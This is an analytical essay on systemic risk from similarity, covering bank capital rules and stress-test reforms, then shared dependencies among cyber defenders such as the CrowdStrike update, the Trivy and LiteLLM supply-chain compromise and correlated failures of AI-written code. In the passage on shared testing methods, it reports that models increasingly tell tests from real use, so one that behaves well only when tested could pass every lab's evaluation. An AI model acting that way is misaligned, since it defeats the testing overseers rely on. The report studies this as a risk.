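A bank that differs from its peers can still add to systemic risk. Research on listed European banks between 2005 and 2020, summarised by Euromed Economists in 2025, found that the effect of a crisis depends heavily on banks' business models. In financial turmoil, banks that focus on investment tend to amplify risk, partly because they borrow more. In a country of traditional lenders, such a bank would score as highly unusual on León and colleagues' measure, which treats differences in borrowing the same as differences in lending.

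## What macroprudential regulation did about similarity

Before 2008, regulators mostly set capital requirements according to how likely each bank was to fail. Haldane and May describe the usual aim as giving every bank the same small chance of failure, such as 0.1%. They argue that regulators should instead even out the cost of each bank's failure to the system, so that the banks that could do the most damage would hold the most capital.

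Suppose Coast has grown so much that its failure would do eight times as much harm as Valley's. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year, Coast's expected harm is eight times Valley's. To make the two equal, Coast's chance of failure must fall to 0.0125%. Coast then needs twice as much capital as before if large losses have a tail exponent of 3, and four times as much if the exponent is 1.5.

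Haldane and May compare such banks to the "super-spreaders" that health officials focus on in an epidemic. Similar thinking went into Basel III, the international agreement on bank regulation that followed the crisis. Its rules consider a bank's size and its links to other firms, but they barely consider how similar it is to those firms.

### How the main instruments work

Regulators express most capital requirements as a share of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. A large American bank has to meet the sum of four requirements:

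| Requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | The same for every bank |
| Stress capital buffer | At least 2.5% | The bank's own result in a stress test |
| Countercyclical buffer | Usually 0–2.5% | Whether lending is booming |
| Surcharge for the most important banks | 1–3.5% under Basel III | Size, complexity and links to other firms |

National authorities raise the countercyclical buffer in a boom and cut it in a downturn. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100, capital of 12 and a capital requirement of 12%, of which 2% is the countercyclical buffer. If it loses 2, it has assets of 98, but its remaining capital of 10 supports only 83, so it has to shed about 15 by lending less or selling assets. If the regulator removes the buffer, the bank can keep all its remaining assets, which interrupts the cycle of forced sales. The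 Bank of England cut its buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020 and raised it to 2% in 2023. The US Federal Reserve kept its own at zero through 2025.

The surcharge applies to eight American banks. A group of small banks with the same loans could do as much damage by failing together, but none of them would have to hold the extra capital. Goodhart and Wagner describe this "too many to fail" problem as the small-bank equivalent of "too big to fail".

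Liquidity rules make a bank less likely to run out of cash. Basel III requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and to have enough stable funding for the assets it cannot sell quickly. Haldane and May expected such reserves to make fire sales less likely, and limits on short-term borrowing to stop banks from passing cash shortages to one another.

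In a stress test, the regulator estimates how much capital each bank would lose in an imagined recession. *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Juan Matias De Lucchi, Levy Economics Institute, 2026) describes the American version, in which unemployment rises to at least 10% and the prices of houses, commercial property and shares all fall. A bank's stress capital buffer equals the largest projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of dividends, or 2.5% if that is higher. If a bank's ratio would fall from 13% to 10.2% and its dividends come to 0.6%, it needs a buffer of 3.4%.

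The test puts all the large banks through the same scenario, but it leaves out the contagion that would follow if several of them got into trouble together, as Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and formerly its vice chair for supervision, pointed out in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). The Bank of England tried to include such effects in an exercise completed in 2024. It asked roughly 50 banks, insurers, pension funds and other firms how they would respond to one market shock, and then how they would respond to each other's responses. Some firms turned out to be counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make.

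### What the new rules achieved

Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, recalls that the first American stress test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions and found that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Nine of the ten raised what they needed from private investors within six months. Since the crisis, large American banks have raised their capital from roughly 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) puts the increase in common equity, the most dependable kind of capital, at over $1 trillion.

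These figures show that banks have more capital, but not that the rules prevented a crisis. The 2020 recession was a poor test of the rules because governments supported the economy so heavily. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, but it had not yet taken part in the Federal Reserve's stress test.

The test may not have caught the problem. De Lucchi argues that it counts the extra income that banks earn when interest rates are high but misses much of the fall in the value of their bonds. It also assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, so it doesn't cover a recession in which they stay high. The projected fall in capital ratios shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026, which De Lucchi attributes to higher projected revenues, not smaller losses. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital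 changes at stake* that the 2026 decline was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the test in 2020. If De Lucchi is right, the banks that took the test are all short of capital for the same event.

### More capital for banks that stay alike

More capital protects similar banks without making them less similar. If Valley and Coast each split their loans half and half, capital of 13 instead of 10 would let both survive the disastrous harvest, and a regulator might reasonably be satisfied. But a harvest that cost them more than 26% of their farm loans would still close both banks at once.

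The heavier the tail of the loss distribution, the more capital banks need to make up for missing diversity. Suppose two specialised banks each fail 1% of the time, independently, so both fail together 0.01% of the time. If losses are evenly distributed up to a maximum, two half-and-half banks need only about 0.3% more capital than the specialised banks to match that joint failure rate. If losses have a tail exponent of 3, they need almost three times as much capital. With an exponent of 1.5, they need about 17 times as much, which no real bank could hold.

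In 2011 Haldane and May wrote that regulators had put little effort into assessing diversity across the financial system, and even less into rewarding it. None of the four requirements in the table has changed that, and none resembles the minimum distance between portfolios that Beale and colleagues modelled. A European Union instrument comes closer, because it lets authorities demand extra capital against a single class of loans. Germany introduced such a buffer, of 2% on home loans, in 2023. This discourages banks from crowding into the same asset, but they could still all move into another one.

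### Charging banks for moving together

Goodhart and Wagner proposed in 2012 that a bank's capital requirement should depend on how closely its results follow those of the banking sector. They rejected direct limits on what banks may do, because banks can resemble each other in too many ways for a regulator to measure and control one by one. They preferred to adjust existing requirements while leaving the average unchanged.

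Suppose the average capital requirement is 10%, but the banks that move most closely with the sector need 11% and those that move least closely need 9%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets could then free £2 billion of capital by moving from the first group to the second. The banks most likely to fail together would have more capital, and every bank would have a reason to differ from the others. Each could choose the cheapest way to do so, such as changing its loans, funding or trading strategy. Banks would not have to take less risk overall, which Goodhart and Wagner count as an advantage over simply raising requirements. The higher requirement would also make banks pay for a harm that otherwise falls on other people. A regulator could calculate each bank's requirement from profits or share prices, without knowing what the bank holds.

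Correlations between banks rise in a crisis, so a charge based on their level would increase capital requirements at a bad time. Goodhart and Wagner therefore suggest ranking banks against their peers. But a ranking doesn't measure how alike the banks are as a group. If Valley and Coast are equally large and equally volatile, they are always equally correlated with the average of the two. That correlation is about 0.71 when they specialise in unrelated assets and 1 when they are identical. They tie in both cases, so the charge would give them no reason to differ. The ranking is more useful with many banks, but they could all still drift towards the same mixture of assets without changing order.

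A bank could also lower its correlation with the banking sector by adding risk. Suppose the sector's weekly volatility is 3%, and a bank moves one for one with the sector but also has unrelated ups and downs with a volatility of 2%. Its correlation with the sector is 0.83. If it takes on another unrelated gamble with a volatility of 4%, the correlation falls to 0.56, which lowers its capital requirement. But the bank would lose just as much as before in a general crisis, and its total volatility would rise from 3.6% to 5.4%. A regulator could partly prevent this by also basing the capital requirement on the bank's total risk.

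Past share prices would also fail to reveal links that appear only when banks reach their debt limits and have to sell.

No major regulator appears to have adopted the proposal. The argument for it is still strong, because it targets the cause of joint failure, while a larger buffer only helps banks survive it. But a workable version would need a measure that banks cannot improve by gambling, and probably some information about what they own.

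### Rules that can make banks more alike

Some rules encourage banks to hold similar assets. De Lucchi gives the usual American risk weights as 0% for government bonds, 50% for most mortgages and 100% for most company loans. If banks must hold capital equal to 10% of their risk-weighted assets, a £100 mortgage needs £5 of capital and a £100 company loan needs £10. If each earns £1 a year after costs, the mortgage returns 20% on its capital and the company loan returns 10%. The weights therefore make mortgages more attractive to every bank that uses them. Banks don't always follow such incentives, though, and most American banks bought very few of the highly rated mortgage securities that earlier weights had favoured.

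Liquidity rules can have a similar effect because only certain assets, notably government bonds, count as easy to sell. Goodhart and Wagner add that supervisors spread "best practice" in risk management, which at the extreme would make all institutions react to a shock in the same way. They also warn against treating insurers and investment banks like ordinary banks. If all these institutions follow the same rules, they reach their limits at the same time, leaving nobody to buy the assets they have to sell.

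The countercyclical buffer gives banks a less obvious incentive to invest in the same things. In *The Disturbing Interaction between Countercyclical Capital Requirements and Systemic Risk*, Horváth and Wagner (2017) accept the case for lowering requirements when the whole banking sector is short of capital. But this relief protects a bank only against losses that it shares with the others. The bank that lost 2 in the earlier example can keep its assets if most banks lost money too, because the regulator then removes the buffer. If it loses the same amount alone, the buffer stays and it has to shed 15.

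This is close to Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument about rescues, except that the help is a lower capital requirement, which a bank can receive without failing. Horváth and Wagner conclude that systemic crises can become more likely as a result. In their model, requirements that reward banks for being less correlated do better than countercyclical ones because they reduce both herding and swings in lending. Wagner and Goodhart had already proposed such requirements. The result is theoretical, though. Nobody has established that real banks herd for this reason, and a buffer of 1% or 2% may be too small to influence what they invest in. The model supports adding some charge for similarity to the countercyclical buffer, but gives only a weak reason to abandon the buffer.

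### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

In the stress test, the Federal Reserve applies its own models to every bank to estimate losses. For years it published general descriptions of these models but kept many details secret. Banking associations sued in December 2024. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, they considered this secrecy a breach of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules. Because the test results help determine how much capital a bank must hold, the associations wanted the public to be able to comment on the models and scenarios first.

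The Federal Reserve had announced that month that it would make the test more transparent, and in October 2025 it published the models and asked for comments. It argued that banks could plan better if they knew how much capital each line of business would require, and might then lend more. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had made a similar argument in reply to Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor. It expected transparency to have considerable benefits and few drawbacks, and thought most fears that banks would game the test were misplaced.

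Barr voted against the proposal. One of his objections was that banks would invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on the Federal Reserve's models, until a "model monoculture" developed. Another was that banks would crowd into whatever assets the models treated leniently.

Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 8% in a severe recession, but the models project a loss of 8% for the first and only 5% for the second. A bank that moves £100 million from the first kind to the second reduces its projected losses by £3 million, but would still lose just as much in the recession. The harm is limited if one bank works this out for itself, but if all the banks read it in the same document, they may all end up with the same loans and too little capital behind them.

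Barr has better evidence for gaming than for a monoculture. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing them would have become prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, which arose while many details of the models were still confidential. Secrecy had therefore not prevented gaming, though publication could make it easier. Barr also cites the supervisory stress tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Those tests became formulaic before 2008 and missed the growing danger. Neither case involved banks becoming alike because they had studied the same model, so that effect remains a prediction.

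Similarity is also a reason to publish the models. When the capital of every large bank depends on one set of models, a mistake in them affects all the banks, and outsiders can find mistakes only if they can read the models. Barr replies that banks will complain about errors that raise their requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them. That seems likely, so the benefit depends on whether academics and other independent readers comment. On gaming, supervisors quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, said they would monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure banks held enough capital. This could catch a manoeuvre by one bank, but supervisors would have to compare portfolios across banks to catch a drift by all of them.

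The models also changed. Barr estimated that the new versions for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve decided to keep existing stress capital buffers until 2027 while it worked on the changes, as Bloomberg Government's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) reported. The June stress test results therefore had no effect on the buffers. Barr dissented again, and argued in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026) that banks' requirements should reflect their current risks.

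The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Bao Yilong (2026), writing for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, names Barr as the only opponent. The Federal Reserve will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. It expects this to help cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

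When risk is rising, averaging test results over two years keeps a bank's buffer below the level its latest result calls for. If the results call for a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, the bank will have to hold only 4% in the second year. De Lucchi raises this objection, but notes that averaging would make requirements slightly stricter at present because projected capital losses have been shrinking.

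Barr would have preferred to separate the test from capital requirements. Most banks would hold a fixed buffer, and the Federal Reserve could vary its models and scenarios without publishing them in advance. The legal case for disclosure would disappear, and banks would gain little by studying the test, which would protect the variety of their risk models. Barr concedes that a fixed buffer would match each bank's capital to its business less closely.

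### Deciding which firms are systemically important

The American rules for systemically important firms also apply to some financial companies that aren't banks. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, can place such a company, for example a large insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Two thirds of the council's voting members, including the secretary, must first agree that the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

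In March 2026 the council voted unanimously to propose looser guidance, which, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, would largely bring back its approach of 2019. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) sets out the main changes:

- The council would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market, and would consider a single company only if that failed.
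- It would designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and would take into account how likely the company was to get into trouble.
- A "threat" would have to be serious enough to inflict severe damage on the wider economy. Under the 2023 guidance, it was enough that events could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support economic activity.
- The council would tell a company or its regulators what they could do to avoid a designation.

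If the aim is to reduce expected harm, it makes sense to consider how likely a company is to fail, since a disaster that is a tenth as likely causes a tenth of the expected damage. But that probability is hard to estimate for the companies that matter most. Before 2008, the banks with the most mortgage securities looked no riskier than the others by common measures. A council relying on these measures could easily have concluded that a designation was not worth the cost.

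The immediate effect would be small, because FSOC hardly uses this power. According to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, FSOC has designated no company in over a decade, and the last designated companies came off the list during the first Trump administration. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations had not met once in the five years under review, although its charter requires quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that no company had come up for designation. The guidance was still a proposal when the inspectors reported in July. The Treasury's account of FSOC's September meeting, reproduced in *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes.

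Starting with activities makes more sense for risks that come from similarity. The funds that lost money in August 2007 and the pension funds that sold gilts in 2022 did damage because many of them had the same positions, and a regulator looking for one dangerous company would probably not have found one. But under the proposal, the council would often depend on other agencies to act. It could notify an agency of a risk and ask for a written reply by a deadline. If the reply was inadequate, it could recommend stricter rules, but the agency would not have to adopt them. The council's own power to designate covers individual companies and payment, clearing and settlement activities, but not investment strategies that many firms share.

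## What AI defenders have in common

Banks publish accounts, so a regulator who wants to know how similar they are has something to compare. A hospital or a software maintainer keeps no such record of its defences. It may not even know everything it relies on, because many security products contain other companies' models and code. The nearest thing to a bank's portfolio is the list of products, data and advice on which a defender depends:

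| Dependency | What defenders use it for | How one fault can reach many of them |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Finding flaws, sorting alerts, monitoring other AI systems | Every product that uses the model misses the same attack, or stops when the model's supplier has an outage |
| Scanners | Checking software for known flaws and exposed passwords | A scanner often has access to passwords and keys, so a tampered version can steal them |
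| Endpoint protection | Watching each computer for signs of an attack | It has deep access to the computer, so a bad update can crash it |
| Software libraries | Ready-made code for common tasks | A malicious version runs wherever someone installs it |
| Threat data | Lists of known malicious files and addresses | An omission carries over into every product that uses the list |
| Official guidance | Deciding what to install and what to repair first | Everyone makes the same choice and leaves the same gap |
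| Timing of updates | Getting repairs quickly | Everyone installs the same bad version within hours |

### How many defenders one fault can reach

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Programmers and their automated systems install it 15–20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store for libraries in the programming language Python. PHP, another programming language, runs on an estimated 70% of websites, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). These figures overstate the number of separate defenders, since one company's systems may install the same library many times a day, but they show how widely a single fault could spread.

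The most advanced foundation models come from a small group of companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of increasingly capable models. This is only a rough guide to the number of suppliers, because developers don't have to publish such plans. The report's first edition, in January 2025, warned that if organisations in critical sectors all rely on a few AI systems, one flaw could disrupt many of them at once.

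A company can use LiteLLM to avoid depending on a single AI supplier, but it then depends on LiteLLM to reach all of them. Spreading risk in software often creates this problem, because the component that connects a defender to several alternatives can become one that every defender shares.

Defenders can also share a method without sharing a supplier, as banks did when they all used value at risk to measure risk. AI laboratories test their models before release, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. If the laboratories all test in similar ways, a model that behaves well only during tests could pass them at every laboratory.

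### Whether the banking model fits

Beale and colleagues modelled the trade-off between individual and joint bank failures. They suggested that their model could apply outside finance when a system has several distinct risk factors, its members can vary their exposure to each one, the effects of those exposures add up, and a member fails when the total passes a threshold.

AI defenders only partly meet the condition that risks be distinct. Two security products may use the same foundation model or library, so counting products can overstate the number of separate risks. Models from different companies may also make the same mistakes.

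Defenders can vary their exposure, though less freely than banks. A bank can put any share of its money into an asset, but a defender usually either installs a product or does not. A large organisation can still protect some computers with one product and the rest with another, or wait before installing updates. A small organisation that buys a ready-made service may have to accept whatever comes with it.

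The idea of a threshold fits outages better than data theft. A hospital can keep treating patients until too many of its computers are down. Spare machines, backups and paper forms absorb losses before the hospital has to stop, as capital does for a bank. They do little against data theft, since one stolen password may expose all the data.

The most doubtful condition is that effects are additive. Suppose there are two hospitals and two security tools, and each tool independently has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. The results depend on how the tools work together. The third row gives the earlier result for two banks with evenly distributed losses.

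| Arrangement | A given hospital or bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One tool at each hospital, and not the same one | 10% | 1% |
| Both tools at both hospitals, and an attacker must get past both | 1% | 1% |
| Two identical half-and-half banks | 2% | 2% |
| Both tools at both hospitals, and trouble with either is enough | 19% | 19% |

In this example, uniform diversification has no downside if an attacker has to defeat every layer. Each hospital becomes a tenth as likely to fail, and the two are no more likely to fail together than when they had different tools. But if a problem with either tool is enough to make a hospital fail, adding a second tool makes each hospital less safe and joint failure 19 times as likely. Banks fall between these extremes because a good return on one asset can partly make up for a loss on another.

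The same figures apply to outages. Suppose each hospital divides its computers equally between two products, and a faulty update to one of them stops every computer that runs it. The second row describes a hospital that can manage with half its computers, and the last row describes one that needs more than half.

A real tool can fail in both ways, by missing an attack or by letting the attacker in. Suppose a tool has a 10% chance of missing an attack and a 1% chance of being the attacker's way in:

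| Tools at each hospital | Every tool misses the attack | An attacker gets in through a tool | A given hospital fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

The second tool helps a great deal, but each one after that does slightly more harm than good. Two hospitals with the same two tools fail together 3% of the time, compared with 1.2% if each had a single, different tool. This is the same trade-off as in banking, and in this example it comes entirely from the chance that an attacker gets in through a tool itself. Two hospitals with two tools each and none in common would fail together less than 0.1% of the time, but that requires four tools with unrelated weaknesses, which may not exist. All these probabilities are invented, but the example suggests that anyone applying the banking result to a security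 product should ask how much access the product has, as well as how many people use it.

### A faulty update: CrowdStrike in July 2024

Uniform diversification explains a joint failure only if each defender had spread its risk over several measures and the event was severe enough to defeat the whole combination. If the failure of one shared product was enough, and would also have stopped a defender that relied on that product alone, the cause was concentration. The best-known recent failures fit concentration better, though parts of them come close to uniform diversification.

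CrowdStrike sells endpoint protection, mostly to large organisations. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers an update that made its program look for a 21st item in a list of 20, and their Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. It said the disruption was so wide because companies that run critical services used CrowdStrike. A supplier's share of the whole market can therefore badly understate the damage it could do.

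This was a case of concentration, because trouble with one product was enough to crash a hospital's computers, even if the hospital had ten other security products. The update reached each customer directly, so it was a common exposure, although airline passengers and other firms then suffered from their suppliers' failures. In one respect, the customers resembled the banks that replaced local mortgages with the top tranches of mortgage pools. Each customer had reduced its own risk of an attack on its computers, but had taken on a risk that it shared with every other customer.

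### A security scanner as the way in: LiteLLM in March 2026

Trivy is a free scanner, run by the company Aqua Security, that many organisations use to check their software for known flaws. In March 2026 it gave attackers a route into the organisations it was supposed to protect:

1. On 19 March an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a tampered version. It was available for about three hours, and a related component that runs the scanner automatically was unsafe for about twelve, according to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The tampered component stole passwords and keys before carrying out the normal scan.
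2. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their own security checks, and the attacker obtained a key that allowed the publication of new LiteLLM versions.
3. On 24 March the attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stole credentials from the computers that installed them.

The sources closest to the attack agree that the attackers got in through a security tool. PyPA's formal advisory, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), traces the exposed key to Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents this only as what the developers believe happened.

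LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is easier to believe, because PyPI runs the store and counted more than 119,000 downloads. At the usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only about 68,000 in 40 minutes, even if every one had fetched a malicious version.

The attack combined concentration with contagion. Trivy's users shared an exposure because they relied on the same scanner. The failure then spread from Trivy to LiteLLM and on to LiteLLM's users, some of whom may never have heard of Trivy. Unlike losses on loans between banks in Haldane and May's model, this kind of damage does not shrink as it spreads. An attacker who copies one developer's key can use it to tamper with a library that thousands of others install. PyPI describes a cycle that continues as long as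 it yields more credentials.

Trivy also led to a breach at the European Commission. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, concluded with high confidence that the attacker had obtained a key to the Commission's cloud account through the scanner. The attacker took data belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. According to a count by the security firm Mandiant, cited in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), the wider campaign reached more than 1,000 environments run by online software services.

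The Commission's breach comes closest to the banking result. Standard advice is to scan software for flaws and keep the scanner up to date, and the Commission received the tampered version of the scanner through its normal update channels. Like a bank that diversifies, it had taken a sensible step to protect itself that exposed it to the same event as many others. But the resemblance is only partial, because the attacker needed to compromise only the scanner, not a whole set of defences.

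Some users of the same products escaped because they had installed them differently, so defenders can evidently gain some diversity without giving up a good product. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version automatically. The rest are "pinned", meaning they stay on a chosen version until someone changes it. LiteLLM found that customers who ran its official packaged version were safe because that package uses pinned components. People who built Trivy from its source code were also safe. In May 2026, when attackers tampered with a library from the AI company Mistral, LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not use the library.

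After March, LiteLLM's developers strengthened their release system with isolated environments and more checks. LiteLLM (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 this system built, signed and published another malicious version. A digital signature lets users confirm that a release comes from its real publisher, but it gave no protection here because the publisher's own system had signed the malicious release. Users who trusted LiteLLM and also checked its signatures were relying on the same release system for both safeguards.

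### One model for many defenders: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. These organisations had a common exposure, because if the model overlooks a flaw at one of them, it may overlook the same flaw at the others.

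Whether this makes joint failure more likely depends on what the model replaces. Suppose two organisations have the same serious flaw. Each organisation's reviewers have a 40% chance of missing it, independently of the other's. The model has a 20% chance of missing it at both organisations, and otherwise catches it at both.

| Who looks for the flaw | A given organisation misses it | Both miss it |
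|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 40% | 16% |
| Its own reviewers and the shared model | 8% | 3.2% |
| The shared model alone | 20% | 20% |

Adding the model to the existing reviewers makes joint failure less likely, even though every organisation uses the same model. If the organisations replace their reviewers with the model, each is still safer than before, but they miss the flaw together more often. The last row shows concentration, which could result from each organisation sensibly choosing the better of two options. The calculation assumes that the model and the reviewers miss flaws independently, and it leaves out the chance that an attacker gets in through the model's access to an organisation's code.

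It is also unclear how well the model worked as a layer of defence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Glasswing is therefore an example of a shared dependency, but not yet evidence of joint failure.

### The outages of November 2026

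In one week of November 2026, failures at several large American organisations looked to many people like a single event. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations that the organisations gave:

| Organisation | Date | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 11 or 12 November | A failure during a server upgrade, which Microsoft traced to a hidden defect in a network fix |
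| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 13 November | A malfunction in its own network |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| Apple | 17 November | An internal update |
| Marriott | 17 November | An unspecified technical issue |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | 17 November | Routine maintenance |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to patches for PHP. AI had helped find serious flaws in the language in October, and organisations were hurrying to install the patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*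 (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days.

Some officials went further and blamed the rush to repair flaws for the recent outages in general, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). Senator Mark Warner took a similar view, while the head of research at Downdetector, a website that collects reports of outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, 2026). These explanations fit the statement that the outages were not linked, since unconnected organisations can each break something while hurrying through the same kind of work.

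However, there is little evidence of a general patching problem. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) reviewed nine incidents from that week, including one at Anthropic, and found explicit reports of patching only for the NSA. Microsoft had begun installing its faulty network fix in the summer, so the PHP alert in October cannot have prompted it. Independent investigators might have settled the question, but the federal board that reviews major cyber incidents has had no members since January 2025. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the affected organisations have largely investigated themselves.

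On present evidence, most of these outages were separate failures that happened close together. The JPMorgan outage also involved contagion, because the bug at one bank delayed online payments at others. The NSA's outage came from a common exposure, since every organisation that uses PHP had to install the same repairs, but only one of the nine is known to have failed for that reason. None of the outages is an example of uniform diversification.

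The NSA's case resembles a fire sale in that repairing a dangerous flaw quickly is prudent for each organisation but can cause trouble when all of them do it at once. The feedback loop is weaker than in finance, because one organisation's failed repair usually doesn't affect other organisations' computers. But there is some feedback, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it repairs. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers now use language models for this. Each new patch therefore puts more pressure on everyone who has not yet installed it.

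Delaying updates has its own risks. PyPI suggests that users wait before installing new versions of libraries, for instance by three days, so that researchers have time to spot malicious code, but install security fixes at once. This would have protected people from the malicious LiteLLM versions in March. But if everyone waited, fewer users would be able to report malicious code. In March PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first 79 minutes after the attacker's upload. With fewer such reports, PyPI would have to rely more on researchers who scan new releases without installing them in the ordinary way.

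## Whether different AI models fail independently

Some of the hospital calculations assumed that two security tools miss attacks independently. Under that assumption, if each misses 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. Tests so far suggest that well over 1% would get past two AI models from different companies with the same 10% miss rate. Models from different companies make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance, though adding a second model usually still helps.

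### Separately written programs

Software engineers hoped for similar independence long before AI models could write code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If three versions fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to count as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs.

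Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, and independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them. Knight and Leveson warned that they had studied one small program. They concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was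 useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Five coding agents, running 23 models from several companies, wrote the missile program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

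Using different agents reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agents.

Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program that caused more than half of all the failures. Voting helps little when two of the three programs share a mistake. At the 95th percentile, where one program or group in twenty does worse, the number of failures fell only from 429 to 419.

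*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader study of 12 models, which wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from a mixture of models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for five programs from the same model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values that a problem permits, and an attacker would probably try such inputs.

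### Why separate work is not enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), published a year before Knight and Leveson's paper, showed how independently written programs can fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others, and if one programmer's code fails on an input, the next programmer's is likely to fail on it too.

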